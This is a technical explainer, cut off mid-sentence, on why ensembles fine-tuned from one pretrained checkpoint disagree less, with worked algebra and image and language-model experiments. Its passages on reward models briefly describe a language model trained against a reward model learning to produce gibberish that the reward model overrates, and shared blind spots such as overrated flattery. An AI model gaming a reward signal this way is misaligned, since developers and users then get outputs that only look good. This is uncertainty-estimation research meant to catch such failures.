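# Loss of ensemble diversity when members are fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint

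## What should disagreement among models reveal, and what does a shared checkpoint hide?

An ensemble is a group of models that predict the same thing, together with a rule for combining their predictions, usually averaging. Combining predictions tends to improve accuracy. The size of the differences between predictions can also serve as a rough estimate of uncertainty, since members that give different answers cannot all be right. This estimate works only to the extent that the members make different mistakes, which is harder to achieve now that language models are usually fine-tuned from a shared pretrained checkpoint.

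Most such models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a large neural network on a general task with a great deal of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The saved weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, form a pretrained checkpoint. In fine-tuning, someone continues training from that checkpoint on a much smaller data set for a particular job, such as sorting reviews or scoring summaries. Almost everyone uses fine-tuning because it needs far fewer labeled examples than training from scratch.

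A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks trained separately on the same task. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) describes the common recipe, in which all members share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of the examples. In a fine-tune ensemble, all members start from one pretrained checkpoint and differ only in their fine-tuning. In a pretrain ensemble, each member comes from its own pretraining run, which takes many times more compute.

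### Why anyone wants the signal

One use of disagreement among models is choosing which data to label. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another model's outputs. They estimated that 100,000 human comparisons between summaries would take more than four years of full-time work, at five minutes each. If the reward model's uncertainty could be used to identify the most informative comparisons, people could label fewer.

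Reward models can also give high scores to gibberish, and training a language model to maximize those scores can lead it to produce such text. An uncertainty estimate would let the developer discount scores for text unlike the data the reward model learned from. It could also let a system hand decisions about unfamiliar inputs to a person. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) lists this use among the reasons for measuring ignorance.

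The usefulness of an uncertainty estimate depends on which kind of uncertainty it measures. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and no model can remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. If two summaries are equally good, human labelers may split evenly between them, and one more label gives the model almost no new information. A method that selects pairs for labeling by total uncertainty, which combines both kinds, would keep choosing such pairs.

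The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which inputs the model has. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Houses with the same price and floor area can have different outcomes, so the result looks random. Adding location as an input removes much of that randomness.

### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

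For one input, an ensemble's total uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

total uncertainty = average member uncertainty + disagreement

Researchers usually interpret the average uncertainty of the members as aleatoric and the disagreement among them as epistemic. There are two common ways to measure this disagreement.

For a model that predicts a quantity, the variance form is the law of total variance. The variance of the pooled prediction equals the average variance the members predict plus the variance of their means. For classification, Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a set of class probabilities as one minus the sum of their squares. The pooled uncertainty is then the members' average uncertainty plus the variance among members in each class's probability, summed over the classes.

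The mutual-information form uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. With p̄ as the average of the n members' probabilities p₁, …, pₙ:

H(p̄) = (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ) + I

The last term, I, is the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of member, which measures how much knowing the member that made the prediction would reveal about the label. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces the popularity of this split to Yarin Gal's 2016 work.

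Take three members and three classes, A, B and C. The table gives entropies in natural units, with the variance form in brackets.

| Members' predictions | Total | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each gives every class one third | 1.10 (0.67) | 1.10 (0.67) | 0 (0) |
| One is certain of A, one of B, one of C | 1.10 (0.67) | 0 (0) | 1.10 (0.67) |
| All are certain of A | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

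The top two rows have the same pooled prediction, one third for each class, so they can't be told apart from the pool alone. Heiss and colleagues compare one to several doctors who all decline to diagnose, and the other to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. It seems reasonable to seek more knowledge when the doctors contradict each other.

The bottom row causes trouble because every number in it is zero whether the ensemble is right or wrong. The zeros are correct if the true class is A, but all three members are wrong if it is B.

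Even the top row is ambiguous, because equal thirds could mean that the outcome is random or that no member has learned anything about this input. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the average member uncertainty includes any ignorance that all the members share. Their example is a language model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequencies of words. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated (words given a 10% probability appear 10% of the time), but they contain no information about the particular sentence. Members of an ensemble of such models would not disagree, so the usual split would label all of the ensemble's uncertainty aleatoric.

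### Spread, or what pooling recovers

Disagreement also has a direct connection to error. The spread of an ensemble is the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction, where loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate the classic result of Krogh and Vedelsby from 1994: under squared loss, with an average as the pooling rule,

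pooled squared error = average member squared error − disagreement

where disagreement is the members' mean squared distance from their own average. So under squared loss the spread and the disagreement are the same number.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 12 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their pooled prediction of 13 has a squared error of 9, and the spread, their average squared distance from the pooled prediction, is 1. If the members instead predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are still 4 and 16, but the pooled prediction is 11, its squared error is 1, and the spread is 9. Disagreement accounts for 90% of the members' average squared error in the second case but only 10% in the first.

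For log loss, the standard loss for language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer to pool predictions by taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one. The spread then depends only on the predictions, so one can compute it without labels. If one averages the probabilities directly, the spread also depends on which outcome occurs. They call the spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, and they call the pooled prediction's remaining loss above the irreducible minimum the invisible part.

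### Shared error

How much of the error is visible depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out a simple model of this for groups of reward models and automated judges. Write the error of member i as

eᵢ = c + uᵢ

where c is a shared part, the same for all members, and uᵢ is an individual part. Assume that all of these parts are independent of each other and average to zero over the inputs. Let every member's error have total variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The shared part then has variance rs² and the individual part has variance (1 − r)s².

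Averaging n members leaves c untouched, because every member has it, and divides the variance of the individual parts by n. The pooled prediction therefore has an expected squared error of

rs² + (1 − r)s²/n

Disagreement behaves in the opposite way. Subtract one member's prediction from another's and c cancels, which leaves only the individual parts. The expected variance among the members is

(1 − r)s²

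This uses the sample variance, which divides by n − 1. Afrin and Shihab divide by n, so their expression has an extra factor of (n − 1)/n.

With s² = 1 and five members:

| Correlation r | Disagreement | Pooled squared error | Pooled squared error with unlimited members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The ensemble with a quarter of the disagreement has more than twice the error, so someone who took disagreement as a measure of ignorance would trust the less accurate ensemble.

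Adding members to an ensemble helps little when their errors are correlated. At r = 0.8, a sixth member lowers the error only from 0.84 to about 0.83. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) notes that the same formula gives the variance of an investment portfolio, where extra assets stop helping if they all rise and fall together.

The comparison assumes that the members of both ensembles are equally accurate, which understates the benefit of pretraining, since a good checkpoint usually lowers s². If fine-tuning from one checkpoint gave s² = 0.4 and r = 0.8, the pooled error would be about 0.34, slightly better than the 0.36 of the more diverse ensemble with s² = 1. Its disagreement would be only 0.08. A fine-tuned ensemble can therefore easily predict better even though its disagreement is a worse indicator of its errors. The formula is also a simplification, because errors differ in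 size between members and some pairs of members are more alike than others.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' outputs can recover the error that the members share without outside information or further assumptions. Suppose that all five reward models give a response a score of 7. The response may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 4 and all five may overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is every statistic computed from them.

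The outside information must also be accurate. Many audits use one stronger model's answers in place of the true ones. Independent noise in those answers enters every member's measured error equally, so it is indistinguishable from shared error and inflates the estimate of r.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows the problem in a small experiment with a deep ensemble and no pretraining. Ten networks were trained to fit a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and flattens on the right, where the noise is large. On the left, all the networks missed the true curve in a similar way, so they disagreed little, and their noise estimates were too high. Their shared error therefore appeared as aleatoric uncertainty, which a user would assume is irreducible.

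They also point out that members sharing a training set differ only through random choices in training. A different training set of the same size would also have changed the predictions, and an ordinary deep ensemble leaves that variation out. When they trained networks on 20 data sets with ten random starts each, the total variation was larger than the deep ensemble's disagreement. They advise treating this disagreement as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty. The bound should be even looser for a fine-tuned ensemble, because its members also share a checkpoint.

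*Can we trust our models?* (2026) also proves a limit, that a model with calibrated epistemic uncertainty cannot express bias through the dispersion of its predictions, but it draws a less general conclusion. It argues that such a model can still deserve trust locally, where the calibration holds. That seems right, but establishing the calibration first requires labels from the region in question.

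### Why one correction factor may not be enough

If an ensemble disagrees too little, its variance can be multiplied by a constant, but choosing that constant requires knowing how correlated the members are. Climate scientists met this problem early because climate models share methods and defects. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, assumed an equal correlation r between all pairs of models and found that the variance among them should be divided by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the variance and 0.75 quadruples it. They thought r might be as high as 0.99, which would multiply the variance by 100, but considered it effectively impossible to estimate at the time because nobody had tested the models on data outside those used to tune them.

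Developers of classifiers and reward models are better off, because they can hold back some labeled examples. The method of Heiss and colleagues scales each member's distance from the ensemble's mean by one constant, adjusts the members' own uncertainty by another, and picks the pair of constants that best fits the held-back examples.

Whether a constant of this kind carries over to other inputs depends on r. In the shared-error model, the ratio of pooled squared error to disagreement is

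r/(1 − r) + 1/n

The correction factor doesn't depend on the total variance s², so the same factor works for easy and hard inputs as long as shared and individual errors keep the same proportion. If the proportion changes, the factor is wrong. For example, with five members and an r of 0.2 on the held-back data, the right factor is 0.45. On unfamiliar inputs where r is 0.8 and s² is still 1, disagreement is 0.20 and the corrected estimate is 0.09, but the actual squared error is 0.84, more than nine times the estimate.

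Such a change is easy to imagine for a fine-tune ensemble, if the checkpoint represents some kind of input badly and every member inherits the fault. A constant can also correct only the average level of disagreement. It leaves the ranking of inputs by disagreement unchanged, so it cannot help anyone choose which examples to label next.

### What can still differ between fine-tuned members

Members that start from one checkpoint are not identical. Several things can still vary between them:

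- The new output layer. Gleave and Irving copied the pretrained weights into every member, replaced the last layer with a random one that outputs a reward, and then trained the whole network, so that every layer could move.
- The order of the training examples.
- The data themselves. Gleave and Irving gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random, separately for each member, so each one learned from about half of the comparisons.
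- Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training.
- Hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses for training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of dropout. Heiss and colleagues note that these affect diversity, although people usually choose them without thinking about it.

Changing the random seed does not always change every random choice in training. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the shuffling of the data, so all three runs in each group used the examples in the same order. Both choices can matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, varied with the new weights and with the data order.

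*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when models are trained from scratch, varying only the starting weights or only the data order gives most of the benefit of an ensemble, with data order slightly ahead. This result should not be assumed to hold for fine-tuning, where only a new layer has random starting weights and the data order varies only over the last, short stretch of training.

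Gleave and Irving suspected this in 2022, when they found that disagreement in their fine-tune ensemble was only weakly related to error. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) suggests how much pretraining can matter. In one grid of runs, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalized, and all members of a fine-tune ensemble share the same pretraining seed. The figure measures variance in overall scores, though, and two models with equal scores can still fail on different inputs.

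## Why do models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay alike?

Fine-tuned members usually differ in their new output layer and in the order of their training examples, but their predictions tend to stay similar. This is partly because fine-tuning rarely moves a network's weights far enough to reach a different kind of solution. Another part of the explanation can be derived algebraically, at least for a simplified network whose pretrained features stay fixed, and the same algebra can be used to predict the inputs on which members will disagree.

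### Basins and the straight-line test

A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space. Each point has a loss, and training moves the network toward points with lower loss. The space has many low-loss regions, so two training runs can reach equally low losses at points that are far apart.

To study how much this matters for predictions, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers from several random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and saved copies during each run. Copies from the same run agreed on most labels. Networks from different starts had weights almost at right angles to each other and disagreed much more often, although they were about equally accurate.

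Fort and colleagues also tried to approximate an ensemble with less compute by perturbing the weights of one trained network. The perturbed copies could lie far from the original in weight space and still make similar predictions. They measured disagreement on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten training classes. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information of the previous section up to a constant factor. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for copies saved during one run, and 0.034 for one kind of perturbation.

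To check whether two networks lie in the same basin, researchers mix their weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights, the mixture is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The researchers measure the accuracy of the mixed network at many values of λ. If accuracy holds up along the whole line, the two networks share a basin. If it collapses partway, there is a barrier between them.

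The test is informative only if the line is straight, because curved paths of low loss connect nearly every pair of solutions that researchers have tried. Fort and colleagues found that networks along such a curved path can make quite different predictions.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, applied the test to fine-tuning. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They fine-tuned copies on other photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest x-rays, with 50,000 training images for each. Pairs of fine-tuned networks generally had no barrier between them, and some mixtures were slightly more accurate than either network in the pair. Pairs trained from scratch on the same data had clear barriers.

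Starting from the same weights removes the barrier between two networks only if those weights come from a network that has already learned something. When two networks started from identical random weights, the barrier was only slightly smaller than when they started from different ones.

Even a briefly trained checkpoint can keep the models fine-tuned from it alike. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes experiments in which a parent network trains for a while and then splits into two children, which see the data in different random orders. In one set of runs, the barrier between the children disappeared once the parent had trained for about five epochs (passes through the data). After that, the randomness in training was too weak to move the children into different basins.

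In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when its members branch from one partly trained parent. On CIFAR-100, single networks averaged 73.44% accuracy, an ordinary deep ensemble of five reached 78.15%, and an ensemble of five branched networks reached 75.92%. Branching kept about half of the gain from ensembling. On the easier CIFAR-10, the branched ensemble was almost as accurate as the ordinary one (94.17% against 94.43%).

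Ensemble members fine-tuned from one checkpoint separate only after nearly all of their training has happened. Fine-tuning also tends to use small steps. Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks generally did better with a learning rate of 0.02 than with 0.1, and on the x-rays they failed to converge at the higher rate. Networks trained from scratch generally did better with the higher rate.

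In their experiments, networks fine-tuned on different data, such as clip art and photographs, still shared a basin, with no barrier between them. These were all image classifiers, and language models can behave differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained language model may lead to a small set of basins instead of a single one.

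### Are the mistakes shared too?

Networks in one basin could still make different mistakes, so Neyshabur and colleagues counted them. The x-rays give the fairest comparison, since pretraining raised accuracy there by only one to three percentage points per disease. Adding up their counts for the five diseases gives the following totals for one pair of each kind:

| Pair of networks | Only one is wrong | Both are wrong |
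| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned from one checkpoint | 13,093 | 25,183 |
| Trained from scratch | 16,207 | 24,363 |

The fine-tuned pair disagreed about a fifth less often and shared slightly more mistakes. Each x-ray label is yes or no, so when both networks are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

The clip art results are less clear. The fine-tuned pair again disagreed less about which images they got right, but they were also far more accurate than the pair trained from scratch (about 74% against 58%). Of the images that at least one network in a pair got wrong, 72% were missed by both networks in the fine-tuned pair and 77% by both in the pair trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks seem to disagree less mostly because they make fewer mistakes. Neyshabur and colleagues are right that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, but their clip art counts don't show that these networks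 share a larger proportion of their mistakes than networks trained from scratch.

The networks' internal features give stronger evidence. Neyshabur and colleagues compared them using centered kernel alignment, a score that is near 1 when two networks represent the same inputs in similar ways and near 0 when they do not. In an early block of the x-ray networks, the score was 0.82 for a fine-tuned pair and 0.01 for a pair trained from scratch. In the last block, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04, respectively. The fine-tuned networks were therefore most alike in the layers closest to the image, which hold general-purpose features.

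### What reordering neurons changes

A barrier between two networks does not prove that they compute different things, because there can be a barrier between a network and a copy of itself with reordered neurons. Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the network's list of weights but leaves its predictions exactly the same.

This led Entezari and colleagues to conjecture that independently trained networks would share a single basin if their neurons were reordered to match. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) provided the first substantial support for this idea, with algorithms that find such an order. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), the original demonstrations needed a particular kind of normalization and networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual, although later work relaxed the normalization requirement. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity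 for Transformers* (2025) reports that a learned alignment also brings independently trained vision transformers closer to sharing a basin.

Aligning more than two networks can leave them imperfectly matched. Lion and colleagues aligned every member of a five-network deep ensemble to one reference member, then mixed the weights of all five at random. On CIFAR-100, the mixtures' accuracy was about 68 points below the members' average before alignment and 45 points below it afterward. Optimizing all the alignments together reduced the gap only to 41 points.

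Reordering leaves every prediction unchanged, so if five diverse networks could all be moved into one basin this way, they would disagree exactly as much as before. Being in one basin therefore can't be what makes ensemble members agree.

Lion and colleagues found more direct evidence for this using distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. They distilled an existing deep ensemble into students that all lay in a single basin. The students recovered much of the accuracy that other single-basin ensembles had lost. So one basin can contain diverse, good networks, but ordinary training from a common starting point does not seem to produce them. The straight-line test is best understood as a sign of how little the members have separated.

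### What one checkpoint costs in accuracy

Few people can compare one checkpoint with several, because pretraining is so expensive that model providers usually release only one copy, as Nam and Lee (2024) point out in *Ex Uno Pluria*. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) could make this comparison in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* because they worked with networks of moderate size.

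The experiments used five ResNet-50s pretrained separately on ImageNet with labels (supervised), and were repeated with five more pretrained on the images without labels (self-supervised). The target tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, a dataset of photographs classified by type of scene. Each task had fine-tune ensembles, whose five members all started from one checkpoint, and pretrain ensembles, whose five members started from separate checkpoints. Every member received a new random output layer, and then the whole network was trained on the target task.

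The table gives each ensemble's accuracy in percent. The last column is for StarSSE, the paper's own method for getting more variety out of one checkpoint.

| Pretraining | Task | One checkpoint | Separate checkpoints | Gap | StarSSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.69 | 0.17 | 97.39 |
| Supervised | CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.82 | 1.17 | 86.30 |
| Supervised | SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.65 | 2.42 | 64.20 |
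| Self-supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 98.14 | 0.17 | 98.06 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 88.10 | 0.77 | 87.63 |
| Self-supervised | SUN-397 | 65.77 | 67.04 | 1.27 | 66.37 |

Ensembles fine-tuned from separate checkpoints were more accurate than those from one checkpoint in every comparison, and the gap was widest on the hardest task. A gap of one or two points matters because ensembling adds only a few points in total. With supervised pretraining on CIFAR-100, a single fine-tuned network averaged 84.47% accuracy. An ensemble of five networks from one checkpoint added 1.2 points, and an ensemble of five from separate checkpoints added 2.4.

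The members of the two kinds of ensemble were equally accurate on average, so the difference must come from how their errors combine. Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured diversity by dividing the rate at which two networks predict different labels by the error rate of the worse one. On CIFAR-100, this ratio was 60% for networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint and 83% for networks fine-tuned from separate checkpoints. At an error rate of about 15.5%, two members gave different labels for roughly 9% of images when they shared a checkpoint and 13% when they did not.

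These accuracy gaps don't measure whether the members disagreed on the images they got wrong, so a small gap doesn't guarantee that the lost disagreement was unimportant. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tune ensemble had about a quarter less disagreement but lost only 1.2 points of accuracy. Someone who relies on disagreement to flag uncertain predictions might care much more about the lost disagreement than the lost accuracy.

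### Why leaving the basin lost the benefit of pretraining

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to push ensemble members further apart with snapshot ensembles, which produce several networks from one long training run. After the first fine-tuning, the learning rate rises again so that the network moves away from its current solution, then falls so that it settles somewhere new. Each cycle adds a member to the ensemble. A higher peak learning rate or a longer cycle moves the network further.

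With strong enough settings, the networks did leave the basin. The table shows the results in percent on CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pretraining, using the same measure of disagreement as above.

| Ensemble of five | Average member accuracy | Disagreement | Ensemble accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned from one checkpoint | 85.96 | 66 | 87.33 |
| Fine-tuned from separate checkpoints | 85.96 | 80 | 88.10 |
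| Snapshots that left the basin | 82.52 | 81 | 85.60 |
| StarSSE | 85.79 | 72 | 87.63 |

The snapshots that left the basin disagreed with each other as much as networks from separate checkpoints. But they had become so much worse individually that the ensemble of all five was less accurate than one ordinary fine-tuned network.

The cause was overfitting. With each cycle, accuracy on the training images rose or stayed at its maximum while accuracy on new images fell. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, and many settings of the weights fit them perfectly. Pretraining favors settings that also suit photographs in general, but the loss on the target task has no term that keeps the weights near them. A network lost more of that advantage as its weights moved further from those settings.

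Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason, since their method used only the target task. They tried penalizing distance from the first fine-tuned network, which raised the average member to 85.65% and the ensemble to 87.26%. The penalty worked by keeping the networks close to the basin, so it didn't show how they could leave it safely. The researchers leave open whether networks would lose the benefit on every route out or only on the routes they tried.

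StarSSE, a more modest approach, fine-tunes one network in the usual way, then trains each of the others from that finished network for one more cycle at a higher learning rate. The others spread out around the first network like the points of a star. Because each new member is only one cycle away from the first network, the members don't drift further away with each cycle.

StarSSE seems to help because it separates finding a good region for the new task from making the ensemble members differ. Ordinary fine-tuning has to do both at once with one learning rate, while StarSSE can use a low rate for the first and a higher rate for the second. On SUN-397 with supervised pretraining, the best peak rate was 32 times the usual one, for an eighth as many epochs. The ensemble reached 64.20% accuracy, which closed about four-fifths of the gap to an ensemble fine-tuned from separate checkpoints, without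 leaving the basin.

That was its best result. On the same task with self-supervised pretraining, it closed a little under half of the gap, and on CIFAR-10 with supervised pretraining, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The large gain on SUN-397 may partly reflect the very low learning rate used for the ordinary ensemble there. Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose that rate because it was best for a single network, and they acknowledge it may not be best for an ensemble.

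Extra variety inside the basin also failed to help on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, StarSSE's members still disagreed more than ordinary fine-tuned ones, but both the individual members and the ensemble were less accurate. More disagreement evidently doesn't reliably indicate a better ensemble under distribution shift.

Another way to make members differ is to vary their training settings and the random changes made to the images. With self-supervised pretraining, doing both raised the ordinary fine-tune ensemble's accuracy on SUN-397 from 65.77% to 66.51%. It also raised the pretrain ensemble's accuracy from 67.04% to 67.49%, so a gap of about one point remained.

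### A linear model of fine-tuning

Unlike the geometry, a simpler model predicts which inputs fine-tuned networks will disagree on. Suppose the pretrained part of the network is frozen and turns each input x into a fixed list of features, φ(x). Fine-tuning trains only a linear output layer with weights w, so the prediction is w·φ(x), the sum of each feature times its weight.

Under squared loss, the training step for an example with features φ(xᵢ) and target yᵢ moves the weights in proportion to

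(yᵢ − w·φ(xᵢ)) φ(xᵢ)

The number in brackets is the current error, and it multiplies the example's feature vector. Every update is therefore a multiple of some training example's feature vector, and the total change in the weights is a linear combination of these vectors. The set of all such combinations is the span of the data, so training can't change the weights in any direction outside it.

Now split the features of a new input into a part inside the span and a part at right angles to it, φ⊥(x). Let w₀ be the starting weights, and assume that some setting of the weights fits the training data exactly. Exactly one such setting lies inside the span; call it w*. After training, the prediction is

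w*·φ(x) + w₀·φ⊥(x)

The data determine the first term, which is the same for every member. The second term is left over from the starting weights. If each starting weight is drawn independently with mean zero and variance α², the variance among members is

α² ‖φ⊥(x)‖²

where ‖φ⊥(x)‖² is the squared length of the part outside the span. Members disagree about an input only to the extent that its features point in directions that the training data did not cover. In terms of the shared-error model of the previous section, the individual error of each member is w₀·φ⊥(x), and the shared error is the difference between w*·φ(x) and the truth.

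Three consequences matter for a fine-tune ensemble:

- If all members start with the same output weights, w₀ is the same for all of them and the disagreement is zero everywhere.
- The order of the data makes no difference in the end. A different order takes the weights along a different path, but every step stays inside the span and training that fits the data exactly can stop at only one point.
- If the frozen features represent an unfamiliar input as a combination of familiar ones, φ⊥(x) is zero, and the members agree no matter how they started.

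### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model represents each response by two features, relevance and flattery. People dislike flattery, so the true score is 2 × relevance − 3 × flattery. The model trains on a single response with features (1, 0) and a score of 2. Because that response contains no flattery, the model can't learn the penalty for flattery from its training data.

Member A starts with output weights (0.3, 0.5) and member B with (−0.4, −0.7). Training moves the first weight to 2 in both. The second weight never changes, because its updates are multiplied by the value of flattery, which is zero in the training example. The members end at (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.7).

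Both correctly give a response with relevance 3 and no flattery a score of 6. They disagree about a flattering response with features (1, 1), whose true score is −1. The table shows what happens to this response under three conditions.

| Condition | Features of the response | Member A | Member B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different starting weights | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Both start at (0.3, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
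| Different starting weights, but the checkpoint represents flattery as extra relevance | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When ensemble members start from different weights, the gap between their scores at least indicates that the input is unfamiliar, whereas members that start from the same weights give flattery the same, equally uninformed score. The last condition is the worst because the members agree on the least accurate score. No choice of seeds could make them disagree, since the information needed to separate flattery from relevance was lost before fine-tuning began.

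### Is the disagreement the right size?

Even in the best of these conditions, the gap was 1.2, while both members were wrong by more than 2. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, compares the ensemble with an exact Bayesian calculation to explain why the size of the gap should not be trusted.

A Bayesian begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true weights, and updates it on the data. Suppose that the prior gives each weight mean zero and variance τ². After the update, the variance of the prediction at x is

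τ² ‖φ⊥(x)‖²

This is the ensemble's formula with τ in place of α, so the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. If true weights are typically around 3 and starting weights around 0.6, the ensemble understates the variance by a factor of 25. Developers usually choose the starting scale to make training work well, so there is no reason to expect it to match the size of the true weights.

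Young checked the formula by simulation, with 60 features, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members. The measured variance followed α²‖φ⊥(x)‖² with a median error of 1.9% as α varied by a factor of several hundred. The variance matched the Bayesian answer only where α equaled τ.

Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty, which seems a little too strong for the linear model. There, the formulas for ensemble disagreement and Bayesian uncertainty differ only by a constant factor, so both rank inputs in the same order, and a single correction factor would make their sizes match.

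That defense depends on conditions that a fine-tuned ensemble can easily break. If all members start from the same output weights, α is zero, so the variance is zero and multiplying it by a factor cannot correct it. The Bayesian calculation also assumes that the checkpoint's features are right. With the checkpoint that represents flattery as relevance, it too would give zero variance for the flattering response.

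Young proves another result in which members start differently and still end up agreeing, this time for networks trained on many simulated problems. In each problem, a hidden coin flip determines which answer is likely at the test point, and the data don't reveal how it landed. The best prediction is an even split, so every well-trained member learns to predict that. Disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Each member was properly unsure, but disagreement between members no longer reflected that uncertainty. Fine-tuning on one small data set is closer to the linear case, so this result matters mainly for models trained across many tasks.

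### Where the linear picture fails

Most fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the features change too. In the x-ray networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, similarity to the pretrained checkpoint was 0.62 in the first layer but only 0.05 in the last block. Two fine-tuned networks were more similar to each other than to the checkpoint at every depth measured, which suggests their features had moved partly in the same direction. On clip art, the pattern was less regular, and the last block of a fine-tuned network was more similar to the checkpoint's than to the other fine-tuned network's.

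When fine-tuning also updates the features, the output layer's starting weights affect more than the feature directions missing from the data. Gradients reach the earlier layers through the output weights, so members with different output layers change their features differently. They can then disagree even about inputs that a frozen checkpoint would have represented identically, provided that the earlier layers still distinguish those inputs.

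Training on the same data in a different order can also lead to a different final network, because early examples change the features that later examples pass through. Fort and colleagues tested the effects of data order and random starting weights separately in networks trained from scratch. Data order produced disagreement by itself, although random starting weights produced more. The effect of data order grew with the learning rate, so it should be weaker in fine-tuning, where learning rates are usually lower.

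Weight decay, which many fine-tuning recipes include, reduces disagreement among ensemble members by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. In the linear model, fitting the data doesn't counteract this shrinkage outside the span of the training inputs, so differences left over from the starting weights fade as training continues.

The linear model is still useful when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, because the network's output is then approximately linear in all of its weights. The rate at which the output responds to each weight serves as a feature, so the derivation covers the whole network. This approximation also explains the lack of loss barriers between members, because in a linear model with squared or log loss, mixing two sets of weights never gives a higher loss than the weighted average of their losses. The approximation gets worse with higher learning rates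 and longer training, which StarSSE used to obtain more varied members from the same checkpoint.

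## How much disagreement is lost when models share most of their training?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement changes with the amount of shared training in small language models, which the image experiments in the previous section did not do. They fitted a formula to the lost disagreement. The formula covers models that separate partway through pretraining, so applying it to fine-tuning requires extrapolation.

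### Copying a model partway through training

The models were transformers, the standard architecture for language models. They read text one byte (roughly one character in English) at a time and predicted the next byte. They came in six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, or weights. All of them trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational quality. Larger models need more data, so the researchers measured training in bytes per parameter. A full run used 200 bytes per parameter, or about 34 billion bytes for the largest model.

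At each size, the researchers trained one parent model from start to finish. They copied it after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes of training data per parameter and trained each copy to the same endpoint. Each copy started with the parent's weights and optimizer state, then trained on the same remaining data in a different order. For comparison, they also trained an independent model with its own starting weights and data order. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) describes an earlier version of this design for image networks.

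They then measured the spread of each pair, which is how much pooling the two models' predictions lowers their average loss. Dividing the spread between parent and copy by the spread between parent and independent model gives the share of spread that the copy retained. If b is the point of copying and T is the length of the full run, the rest follows this formula approximately:

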